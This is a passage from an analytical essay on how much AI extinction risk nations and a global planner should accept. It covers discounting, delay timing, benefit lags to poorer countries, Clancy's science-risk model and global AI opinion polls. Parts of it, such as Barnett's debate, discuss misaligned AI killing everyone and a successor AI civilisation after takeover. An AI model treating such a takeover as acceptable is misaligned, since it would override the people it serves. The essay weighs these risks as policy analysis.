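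The first result follows from the ceiling on utility. Infinite wealth would lift an American's utility from 6 to 7 at once, but ordinary growth of 2% a year would close half of that gap in about 35 years. A patient planner gives more weight to later centuries, when AI would add almost nothing to people's welfare but extinction would still eliminate it. The cutoff therefore approaches zero as the discount rate does.

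Lower death rates have the opposite effect because they make the future larger. Jones lowers his discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1% a year to −0.45%. Including deaths raises the rate to 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the whole future is worth about 180 years of today's welfare (1/0.0055) without AI and 2,000 years (1/0.0005) with it. Risking 180 years for a chance of 2,000 is worthwhile at any risk below about 91%.

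Most of those 2,000 years belong to people who would not exist without AI. Jones holds the birth rate fixed as a percentage of the population, so if fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster for ever. After a thousand years it would be nearly 150 times larger than without AI. To show that this assumption is unimportant, he considers a world where the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. The population then only doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount at all would accept a risk of up to 50%. He is right that patience still favours the gamble, but the acceptable risk falls from 91% to 50%, so much of the original figure comes from endless population growth.

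A lower discount rate also widens the gap between the cutoffs of countries that get the medicine and those that don't. Suppose two otherwise identical countries both get infinite wealth, but death rates fall in only one. At Jones's usual rate, the cutoff is 30.4% for the country with the medicine and 7.1% for the other. At the lower rate, the cutoffs are 91.2% and 3.1%. A planner who simply added up welfare in both countries would accept a risk of 84% at the lower rate, because the future population of the country with the medicine would dominate the total.

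### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious result. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without advanced AI. If an AI takes over the economy and is aligned with human interests, growth rises to between 5% and 40% a year. If it is misaligned, everyone dies at once. The model assumes that AI does not lengthen lives. The table shows their results for growth of 30% a year. The last column assumes that AI will certainly kill everyone eventually, and shows how many years people would need to have before then for the planner to go ahead.

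| Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1.5 | Years needed before certain extinction, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 118 |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 196 |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 613 |
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 3,567 |

With logarithmic utility, a government that discounted at 5% would reject an immediate 50% risk that a planner discounting at 1% would accept. With γ at 1.5, increasing patience eventually makes the planner more cautious. Patience always has this effect when the catastrophe comes late, because an impatient planner gives little weight to an extinction two centuries away.

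Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as a realistic curvature, so their main result is that the planner should refuse any immediate risk above 0.28%. But this figure depends heavily on where they set the zero point of utility. They measure consumption as a multiple of the least a person can survive on, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. That would make sense only if someone could live on about a dollar a year. It also puts people so close to the upper limit of utility that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's figure of six years, and the same growth rates, curvature and 3% discount rate, the cutoff would be about 16%.

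Growiec and Prettner leave inequality out of their calculation and treat everyone as identical. Even on their assumptions, poorer people would accept more risk if the growth reached them. Someone who consumes 15% as much as the people in the model would accept a risk of up to about 0.7%, more than twice the main figure.

### Do people who don't yet exist count?

The largest disagreement about the future is over whether to count people who may never be born. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that every year's delay in developing very advanced technology loses a great deal of value, because a huge population could be living happily across the reachable universe. Yet he concluded that utilitarians should put safety before speed, because extinction would lose all of that future and a delay only a small part.

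If the future could hold 10^23 lives, a figure from the same essay, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 100 billion lives, more than twelve times the number of people alive today. On this view, almost any delay that made AI safer would be worthwhile, and the difference between American and foreign interests would hardly matter.

On a person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts in his later work on timing, failing to create future people harms nobody. Deaths during a delay then matter much more, since the people who die are the ones who count. However, people alive today may also want their families and languages to continue after they die. A planner who counts those wishes has a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on counting the unborn.

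Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, makes a different case for focusing on the near term. He argues that nobody can predict how a policy will affect the next billion years, noting that experts still disagree even about what housing rules will do over two or three decades. He also argues that an asteroid could leave Earth lifeless, whereas an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive and might build its own civilisation. The AI's victims would be the eight billion people alive at the time, and he thinks we should weigh their deaths against the billions of lives that AI could save or improve.

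He illustrates the comparison with two examples. Delaying AI by a year would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Delaying it by a decade to cut the risk by one point would not be, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die.

His figure of a billion is too high, but correcting it doesn't change either conclusion. About 61 million people die each year, or roughly 600 million in a decade. Waiting a year for a ten-point cut in extinction risk is still worthwhile, because it saves 800 million lives in expectation and loses 61 million. Waiting a decade for a one-point cut is not, because it saves only 80 million and loses 600 million. Waiting breaks even when each year of delay cuts the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, a cut of about 0.4 points a year would be enough to justify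 waiting.

Barnett favours faster development because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that waiting would do little to reduce the danger. Someone who accepts his way of weighing faster development against waiting could still want a long delay if they thought a year of safety work would cut the risk by two or three percentage points.

In the replies to Barnett, Denkenberger objects that the distant future can be left out of the calculation only if it would be almost exactly as good under AI as under humans. Barnett answers that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it, so the benefit would be a few more centuries of human control. Denkenberger responds that even a tiny chance of keeping control permanently would make the expected benefit astronomical again. The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the decision depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate.

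Tremlett argues that a terrorist who used AI to design a lethal virus might kill everyone before AI could maintain its own power stations, leaving no successor civilisation. Another participant, Guthmann, says Barnett cannot call the harms unpredictable while taking the benefits for granted. New drugs need at least seven years to win approval, so even an AI that invented them in 2030 might not change medicine much until the early 2040s. This is a good reason not to expect quick cures, but it is weaker evidence that delay would do little harm, because starting ten years later would still push the cures back by about ten years.

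### Where future people will live

Most future births will be in today's poorer countries. About three babies are born each year for every 100 Africans, and fewer than one for every 100 Europeans. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but less than 3% of its births. A person-affecting calculation therefore leaves out more future people in Nigeria than in Italy, relative to current population. A strict version leaves out nearly everyone conceived after the decision about AI, because even a small change in events alters who meets whom and which children they have.

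Counting future people changes how much the average foreigner stands to gain from AI, though it hardly changes the already small weight on Americans in the global average. A Malawian born in 2080 would probably grow up with most of the benefits that reached Malawi too late for her grandparents. A long diffusion lag is then a weaker reason for the global cutoff to be below the national one.

Someone born after 2050 would lose almost nothing if AI arrived in 2050 instead of 2040, but extinction in 2040 would prevent her from ever living. The more weight a planner gives to people like her, the longer the planner will want to wait for safer AI. A government that counted its own future citizens would also want to wait longer, but the effect would be smaller if the country had few births.

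### How long to wait

A country that finds AI too dangerous today does not have to give it up for ever. In Bostrom's timing model, people face a constant yearly risk of death, and safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by the same percentage each year. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after successful AI, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The next table applies his formula, with 40 years of life remaining without AI and 1,400 with it.

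| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people who wait die of other causes faster than AI becomes safer. If it falls by 90% a year, a short wait removes most of the danger. The longest waits occur at intermediate rates, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes years to accumulate.

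These waits are probably too short, because the model's death rate is too high for a brief delay. An average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year if the risk of dying is the same at every age. But less than 0.8% of the world's people die each year, since most are decades away from the ages when that risk is high. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate lengthens the best wait from eight months to roughly ten years, even after allowing for the ageing of today's population.

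The number of years people could gain matters just as much. If success would bring 60 more years instead of 1,400, the best wait is about 11 years with Bostrom's death rate and the same safety progress, or 12.5 years for people who would get the treatment a decade late.

Discounting lengthens the optimal wait if AI would only make life longer, because most of the extra years are centuries away and count for almost nothing, while the risk of dying at launch is immediate. But if AI would also make life much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because each year of waiting is another year of the worse life and impatient people care more about the near future. The table shows both effects when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

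| Quality of life after AI | No discounting | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

In this case, discounting favours an earlier launch once life after AI would be about 23% better. An improvement of that size would be easier to achieve for a very poor person than for a comfortable American, but only if AI's benefits reached the poor person.

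Safety progress is unlikely to be as steady as it is in the model. Bostrom expects it to speed up once the most powerful systems exist and researchers can test them directly, and to slow again after they solve the easier problems. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards that point and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. This advice depends on whether researchers can study such a system without losing control of it, and whether their employers will stop when they have a valuable product ready to sell.

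Delay can also increase the total risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) distinguishes the danger of living with a technology from the danger of developing it. If people can make deadly viruses but not yet the vaccines to stop them, the danger lasts until better technology arrives. At a risk of 1% a year, 20 years would carry an 18% chance of catastrophe, and ten years about half that. If the danger comes from switching on a new AI, hurrying doesn't reduce the risk, and could increase it if it leaves too little time for safety research.

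### Waiting to learn

Waiting can be valuable even if it doesn't make AI safer, because governments may learn how dangerous AI is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that could raise productivity in many industries but has risks that become clear only over time. They find that society should adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason for slower adoption. Jones attributes the case for delay to damage that is hard to reverse, such as the release of a pathogen.

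In the two-country example, learning more about the risk can bring the developer and foreigners to the same decision. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 40%, an average of 21%. With full pass-through, the cutoff is about 25% for foreigners and about 19% for the developer's citizens, so foreigners would go ahead and the developer's citizens would refuse. If a year of testing would reveal the true figure, both would accept a 2% risk and reject a 40% one. Both would therefore do better by waiting, unless they lost a great deal from the year's delay.

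Bostrom's version allows for imperfect tests. A dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, but one with a 20% risk still passes four times out of five. Under the best policy, the launch date then depends on the test results, so developers launch sooner after repeated passes and keep working after failures.

Barnett thinks people learn mainly by using a technology. Cars, planes and anaesthetics became safer after wide use exposed their faults. Learning this way works when an accident leaves survivors who can correct the mistake. One of his critics points out that the argument supports steady deployment more than speed, since people adapt more easily when change is gradual.

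Uncertain rules can also do harm. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after manufacturers faced a possible extension of their legal liability. A government that wants time to learn about catastrophic risks could therefore do less harm by stating which systems must wait, and for how long, than by leaving every developer of medical software unsure whether they must wait.

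### Who pays for a delay

Old and sick people lose the most from a delay, but Bostrom notes that many would still want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, just as some young people would want an earlier one for their parents. He also worries that the people in charge will rarely be old or seriously ill, and could postpone AI repeatedly, each time for reasons that seem sensible to them.

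The harm from delay also differs between countries. Europe's older population has a higher yearly death rate than Africa's. If AI could prevent all deaths, a year's delay would be worthwhile for Europeans only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for Africans. With a pass-through of 25%, a foreigner would also lose only a quarter as much utility from a year without AI's extra income as one of the developer's citizens would. The average foreigner would therefore probably want a longer wait than the developer's citizens, unless AI brought much larger health gains abroad.

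Rivalry can keep two countries from waiting even when both want to. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a fifth each year, but the leading country is only six months ahead. If it waits six months and then launches, the risk is 17.9%. If both countries waited two years, the risk would be 12.8%. The additional 18 months would save about 400 million lives in expectation, while about 90 million people would die in the meantime. A global planner would wait the full two years, but the leading country might expect its rival to launch anyway and conclude that waiting longer than six months would gain it nothing.

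Two governments could achieve part of what the planner would by agreeing to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and letting inspectors check that the data centres were idle. Bostrom considers this possible if the United States and China are nearly level, but fears that a broader ban could drive work into secret programmes or become permanent. An end date matters to everyone who would benefit from AI because, in this example, after about eight years the risk would be falling so slowly that another year's delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

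## A worked calculation with three groups of countries

A given percentage rise in income adds proportionally more to poorer people's welfare, but they will probably get it later. The first effect raises the globally optimal level of risk relative to the national one, and the second lowers it. The stylised example below combines both effects. It doesn't come from a published study, but it uses Jones's cutoff formula and his figure for what a year of life is worth to an American.

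### The three groups

Everyone has logarithmic utility, u = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of the American average of $40,000.

| Group | People | Consumption per person | Utility of a year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.34 billion | $40,000 (c = 1) | 6.00 |
| Middle | 6 billion | $6,000 (c = 0.15) | 4.10 |
| Poor | 0.75 billion | $1,000 (c = 0.025) | 2.31 |

The poor group resembles the countries in the World Bank's *Low income* profile, which had 767 million people in 2025 and a GDP of $837 per person. The example leaves out roughly a billion people in other rich countries, whose cutoffs would probably be close to the developer's.

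Successful AI multiplies everyone's consumption by four. The developer's citizens get the increase immediately, and everyone else gets it L years later. A catastrophe kills everyone at once. The effective discount rate, ρ (rho), is 4% a year. It covers both the chance of dying before a benefit arrives and any other reason for giving later years less weight. Without AI, incomes do not change.

For the middle group with a ten-year lag, the calculation has four steps:

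1. A steady stream discounted at 4% is worth 25 times its yearly value, so welfare without AI is 4.103 × 25, or 102.57.
2. Quadrupling consumption adds ln 4, or 1.386, to the utility of each year. If the increase came at once, it would be worth 1.386 × 25, or 34.66.
3. Waiting ten years multiplies that gain by e^(−0.04 × 10), or 0.670, which leaves 23.23.
4. Welfare with successful AI is therefore 125.80, and the cutoff is 1 − 102.57/125.80, or 18.5%.

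The 25 cancels out, so the cutoff for any group is

ln 4 × e^(−ρL) / (u + ln 4 × e^(−ρL)),

where u is the utility of a year of life without AI. For the developer, L is zero and the cutoff is 1.386/7.386, or 18.8%.

### How long a wait is too long?

The next table applies the formula to three lags. The last two columns average the middle and poor groups, first counting everyone's utility equally and then counting every dollar equally.

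| Lag | Developer | Middle | Poor | Average abroad, utilitarian | Average abroad, Negishi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| 10 years | 18.8% | 18.5% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| 25 years | 18.8% | 11.1% | 18.1% | 11.6% | 11.1% |

With no lag, both foreign groups would accept more risk than the developer, so the global optimum is higher than the national one. With a 25-year lag, both would accept less, so the global optimum is lower under any welfare weights.

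With a lag of ten years, the middle group would accept slightly less risk than the developer and the poor group much more, so the answer depends on the planner's weights. The global optimum is above the national one with utilitarian weights and below it with Negishi weights, which are very small for people who live on $1,000 a year. But the two averages differ by only 0.6 percentage points. The utilitarian average equals the developer's cutoff at a lag of 10.7 years and the Negishi average at 9.7, so the choice of weights changes whether the global optimum is above or below the national one only if the lag is between those two values.

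Even this small difference depends on the poor group waiting no longer than the middle group, which is unlikely. Only 49% of people in low-income countries have electricity and 23% use the internet, according to the World Bank. If the poor group waited 20 years and the middle group 10, the utilitarian average would fall from 19.2% to 18.7%, just below the developer's cutoff.

These percentages depend on an invented fourfold boom in consumption, so none of them is a recommended level of risk. If AI only doubled consumption, the developer's cutoff would be 10.4% and the middle group's 10.2% with the same ten-year lag. The two cutoffs are equal when the lag is 9.5 years, whatever the size of the boom. The calculation is informative only about which group's cutoff is higher and about break-even points like this one.

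The 9.5-year lag is equivalent to the 68% pass-through in the two-country example, because at a 4% discount rate a gain that arrives in full after 9.5 years is worth 68% of the same gain today. A foreign group can therefore tolerate some delay or some loss of pass-through, but not much of both. If consumption in the middle group eventually rose threefold instead of fourfold, the longest lag at which the group would accept as much risk as the developer would drop to 3.7 years. If consumption only doubled, the group would accept less risk than the developer even with no lag.

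### The choice of discount rate

A lower discount rate reduces the value lost by waiting, so it raises the global optimum relative to the national one. With a ten-year lag, cutting the rate from 4% to 2% raises the middle group's cutoff from 18.5% to 21.7% and leaves the developer's at 18.8%. The table shows the longest lag at which each foreign group would still accept as much risk as the developer.

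| Discount rate | Middle group | Poor group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 years | 95 years |
| 2% | 19 years | 48 years |
| 3% | 13 years | 32 years |
| 4% | 9.5 years | 24 years |

There are good reasons to prefer 2%. Jones's baseline uses that rate. Coefficient Giving uses 4%, but it discounts income, while the example discounts utility. A discount rate for income also accounts for a dollar being worth less to people as they get richer. With logarithmic utility and incomes growing by 2% a year, discounting income at 4% is roughly equivalent to discounting utility at 2%.

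At 2%, the global optimum would remain above the national one even with a lag of ten or 15 years, provided the whole gain eventually arrived. If the middle group grew threefold instead of fourfold, its longest acceptable lag would fall from 19 years to about seven.

Ordinary growth also shortens the acceptable lag, because it gives people abroad more to lose. If incomes everywhere grew by 2% a year without AI, the middle group's limit would fall from 9.5 years to 8.6 at a 4% discount rate, and from 19 years to 16 at a 2% discount rate.

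### Adding longer lives

Suppose success also lengthens lives in the developer country by 25%, counted in discounted years. Welfare with successful AI is then 1.25 times as large, and the developer's cutoff rises from 18.8% to 35.0%:

1 − 6/(1.25 × 7.386) = 35.0%.

With a ten-year lag in income and a 4% discount rate, lives in the middle group would have to lengthen by about 25.5% for it to reach the same cutoff. In the poor group, they would have to lengthen by only about 10%. Equal health gains therefore leave the middle group almost level with the developer, as it was without those gains.

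A 25% gain in discounted years requires a much bigger gain in actual years, because the added years come late. Someone with an average of 40 years left has a constant 2.5% yearly chance of death, which makes up most of the 4% discount rate. Raising the discounted total by a quarter means cutting that chance to 1.7%, which increases the average from 40 years to 59.

If the medicine also took ten years to reach other countries, it would add only about 17% to discounted life there. The cutoff would be 31.1% for the middle group and 40.1% for the poor group. The utilitarian average abroad would be 31.7%, below the developer's 35.0%, whereas with the same lag and no health gains it was slightly above the developer's cutoff. Medicine that reaches other countries late can therefore lower the global optimum relative to the national one, even though it raises every group's cutoff.

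### Changing the other assumptions

With γ at 2, the example no longer gives sensible results, because that curve makes life at low incomes count as barely better than death, or worse. The middle group's cutoff would be 91% even with a ten-year lag, and the poor group's extinction would count as an improvement under the formula.

The combined curve, which is logarithmic up to American consumption and has γ = 2 above it, avoids this problem. It lowers the developer's cutoff to 11.1% but leaves the foreign cutoffs in the table unchanged, because both groups stay below the American average even after quadrupling. At a discount rate of 4%, the middle group would accept at least as much risk as the developer if the lag were no more than about 25 years, instead of 9.5. The global optimum could therefore be higher than the national one even if the benefits spread slowly.

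Lower prices abroad have the opposite effect. The World Bank converts its $837 figure at market exchange rates, but a dollar buys more food and housing in Malawi than in Massachusetts. According to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*, the Bank's income groups do not adjust for this difference in purchasing power. Suppose money goes twice as far abroad, so that the middle group lives as an American would on $12,000 and the poor group as an American would on $2,000. With a ten-year lag and a 4% discount rate, their cutoffs fall to 16.2% and 23.6%, and the utilitarian average falls to 16.8%. The middle group's longest acceptable lag becomes 5.6 years, or 11 years at a 2% discount rate.

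Splitting the world into country groups also hides poverty within them. Our World in Data reports that fewer than 10% of people live in low-income countries, but many of the world's poorest live in middle-income countries. A labourer in rural India with $1,000 a year belongs in the poor group, and would accept the same risk as its members for the same proportional gain. But that gain might reach the labourer later than it reached an engineer in Bangalore.

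AI could also lower incomes abroad. If machines replaced the poor group's exports and permanently cut its consumption by 5%, its cutoff would be negative. Even if the middle group still got its fourfold rise after ten years, the utilitarian average abroad would be 17.4%, so the global optimum would be lower than the national one. A temporary loss would lower the cutoff less. If consumption in the middle group fell by 10% during the ten-year wait and then rose to four times its original level, its cutoff would be 17.9% instead of 18.5%.

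Unequal exposure to harm can have a larger effect. If the catastrophe is a pathogen that kills 10% of people everywhere, and the benefits reach other countries ten years late, the cutoffs are 69.8% for the developer, 69.4% for the middle group and 80.1% for the poor group. If the pathogen kills 20% of people abroad but still 10% in the developer country, the cutoffs fall to 53.1% for the middle group and 66.8% for the poor group. Both are below the developer's 69.8%, so the global optimum is lower under any weights.

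### Clancy's calculation for science as a whole

The closest published calculation concerns biology rather than AI. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, written at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Clancy (2023) asks whether faster science is good for the world if it helps small groups make viruses deadlier than any in nature. He compares the world on its current course with one in which science stops for a year. The pause delays the new danger by a year but leaves people slightly poorer and less healthy for a long time afterwards.

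Clancy introduces the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The child is born just as the dangerous period begins, and the benefits of science arrive only in time for the grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through longer life, or 0.386% in total. It also exposes the child to one more year of danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so with a yearly risk of d, the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The gain and the loss are equal when 2d is 0.386%, which makes d about 0.2%.

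Clancy's full models count everyone on Earth and add up welfare year by year. A genetically engineered pandemic could spread worldwide in weeks or months, but the benefits of a discovery arrive much later. Clancy allows 20 years for science to become technology in the leading countries and another 54 for that technology to reach the average person. He discounts by 2% a year because the world may change so much that past trends no longer predict anything, not because future people matter less. The benefits and harms break even at an extra 0.15% chance of death per year in his simpler model, and at 0.13% in one with more realistic health gains.

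He then compares the break-even with estimates he derived from a forecasting tournament. Forecasts from superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events, imply an extra yearly risk of 0.0021%, while those from specialists in biological risks imply 0.0385%. Both figures are well below the break-even, so faster science raises expected welfare as long as the danger would not end civilisation.

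These percentages are not comparable with the 18.8% in the three-group example, because Clancy weighs one year of ordinary scientific progress against one more year of danger, whereas the example compares a fourfold rise in income with a single gamble. In both calculations, though, harm spreads faster than benefits.

Clancy's equations allow a rough break-even for the leading countries, though he does not work one out himself. People there would wait 20 years for the benefits instead of 74. Putting 20 years into his simpler model raises the break-even from 0.15% to about 0.30%. A government that counted only its own citizens would therefore accept about twice as much yearly danger as a planner for the world.

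Clancy's result supports a lower global optimum more strongly than the three-group example does, for two reasons. One is his 54-year lag. With that lag and his 2% discount rate, the cutoffs in the example would be 10.3% for the middle group and 16.9% for the poor group, both below the developer's 18.8%. But 54 years is probably too long for AI. It is the average of 60 years for income and 48 for health, which are estimates of how far the average person's living standards and life expectancy trail those of the leading countries. Those gaps reflect bad government, war and lack of capital as well as the slow spread of technology.

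The other reason is that Clancy values a year of life at two years of income for everyone, rich or poor. In the three-group example, this assumption would give everyone a cutoff of 40.9% with no lag, and foreigners a cutoff of 31.7% with a ten-year lag at 4%. Any lag would then put the global optimum below the national one. In the original example, a year of life is worth fewer years of consumption to poorer people, and the case for a higher global optimum depends entirely on that difference.

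Extinction changes Clancy's answer because it would also destroy any value in the distant future. Under the specialists' forecasts, pausing science is better if that future is worth more than about 95 to 470 years of the present world's welfare, depending on the model. Under the superforecasters' much lower forecasts, the threshold is about 19,000 to 91,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals. He is reluctant to rely on the calculation alone because he regards such models as "more like thought experiments" than predictions.

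The same addition would lower all the cutoffs in the three-group example without changing their order. Suppose each group values the distant future at 100 years of its present welfare, and AI would not improve that future. With a ten-year lag and a 4% discount rate, the cutoffs fall to 4.4% for the developer, 4.3% for the middle group and 7.4% for the poor group. A planner who counted the distant future would reject most of the risks in the first table. If the developer's government ignored that future and the planner did not, the global optimum would be far below the national one even if AI's benefits reached everyone immediately.

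## What people and governments in poorer countries say about the trade

In theory, someone on a low income should accept more AI risk than an American for the same percentage gain, if the gain arrives soon enough. In surveys, people in poorer countries are often somewhat less worried about AI than people in rich ones. But pollsters have hardly ever asked anyone how much risk they would accept in return for the benefits.

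### Are people in poorer countries keener on AI?

In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. Pew used nationally representative samples and interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries, so the results include people who are rarely online. The table averages the national figures from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) and counts each country equally.

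| Countries | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 high-income countries | 36% | 45% | 16% | 3% |
| Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa, Turkey | 35% | 42% | 15% | 9% |
| India, Kenya, Nigeria | 25% | 39% | 18% | 18% |

Excitement is almost the same in all three groups. Concern is lower in India, Kenya and Nigeria, partly because many people there gave no answer. Among those who did answer, about 30% were mainly concerned, compared with 38% in the high-income countries. The gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small next to the differences between countries at similar incomes, such as the United States, where half were mainly concerned, and South Korea, where 16% were.

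Many people also knew little about AI. Only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard a lot about it, and fewer than half in either country had heard even a little. Among Americans, 47% had heard a lot. The World Bank classes none of the 25 countries surveyed as low-income.

Online surveys find a much wider gap. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with two in five in advanced ones. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80% of Indonesians but only 39% of Americans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

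However, Ipsos warns that its online respondents in countries such as Indonesia, Peru and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Its survey may therefore overstate excitement about AI in these countries, because Poushter and colleagues found in Pew's data that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be excited about AI.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* takes its public opinion charts from Ipsos, so it does not provide independent support for the wider gap. It also reports that the share of people in India who are nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed.

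Two large surveys in September 2026 produced headlines that seem to conflict. Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries (The News International, 2026, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*) and found widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Five days later, Gallup reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of them, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Both findings can be true, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect AI to take people's jobs.

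In both surveys, people in richer countries worry more. Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries are more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tend to fear more for the future, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West."

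A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries, summarised in the Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?*, found the same pattern and suggested several explanations. People in poorer countries may see AI as a way to modernise industries and make up for missing skills. Workers in richer countries know more about information technology, including its dangers, and are more likely to do office work that AI can automate. None of these explanations involves a greater willingness to risk death.

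The main evidence against the pattern is older but covers far more of the poorest countries. In 2021, before ChatGPT, the World Risk Poll asked 125,000 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% worldwide expected it mostly to help and 28% mostly to harm. The foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* puts the share expecting mostly harm at 35% in low-income countries and 51% in eastern Africa. The share was 13% in eastern Asia but 34% in the United States, almost the same as in low-income countries.

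Experience with chatbots may have changed opinions since then, particularly among young people. In 2026 the charity Restless Development and researchers at Makerere and Cambridge universities surveyed young people in ten countries, including Sierra Leone, Nepal and Zambia. The South African technology site Stuff reports that nearly 80% of participants expected AI to improve education.

### What enthusiasm does and doesn't reveal

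A person should want AI to go ahead if they think the risk of catastrophe is below the highest risk they would accept. Someone may therefore be enthusiastic because they expect large benefits, think the danger is small, or would knowingly accept a serious danger to get those benefits. Suppose two Kenyans are equally excited about AI, and neither has heard that it might kill anyone. The first would accept a 20% risk of death for the income she expects, and the second would accept 2%. They would give the same answer to Pew's question, but if both came to believe that the risk was 10%, the first would still want AI and the second would want it stopped.

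Pollsters have asked people whether they worry about catastrophe, but mostly in a few countries. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a catalogue of poll questions, lists 13 on concern about extinction or catastrophic risk, covering ten countries, with average agreement of 49%. Average agreement is 62% for questions about superintelligence and loss of control, and 28% for a separate set on the perceived risk of extinction. Agreement varies so much with topic and wording that these figures are weak evidence of how likely people think a catastrophe is.

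General concern about AI is no longer confined to rich countries. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Their concern could be about jobs, fake videos or extinction.

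A few polls come closer to measuring opinion on the trade itself. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. That is a choice between progress and jobs, and Google has an interest in the answer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, asked only Americans about the pace of development, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

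In an informal web poll, *Should we build ASI*, visitors vote on whether to build an artificial superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. But the visitors are not a representative sample of any country. The poll's utopia also makes everyone richer than the richest person alive today, so voters have to assume that a farmer in Malawi would share fully in the benefits.

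No cross-country survey appears to have asked a representative sample what chance of extinction they would accept for a stated benefit. A useful survey would state the income gain, the extra years of life and how long each would take to arrive, and would ask different people about different levels of risk. The answers would still be rough, since people find it hard to tell small risks apart.

A survey question about the trade would also have to work for people who know little about AI. Gallup tested questions about AI for its 2026 World Poll and found that many people who know of AI but don't use it gave reasoned answers. One such person in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Asking people to weigh four times their income against the end of humanity would be much harder.

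Even good answers might differ from a planner's calculation of people's interests. Bostrom notes that people may hold different beliefs about the danger, care about future generations, misunderstand what would benefit them, or say what sounds respectable. Better information could correct some of these differences, but caring about future generations is not a mistake.

### Do governments want speed, access or safety?

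Governments of poorer countries mostly ask for access to AI. In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in its series held in a developing country. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that stressed sharing AI's benefits widely. The declaration also called for secure and trustworthy AI, but relied on voluntary initiatives and set no limit on risk or the pace of development.

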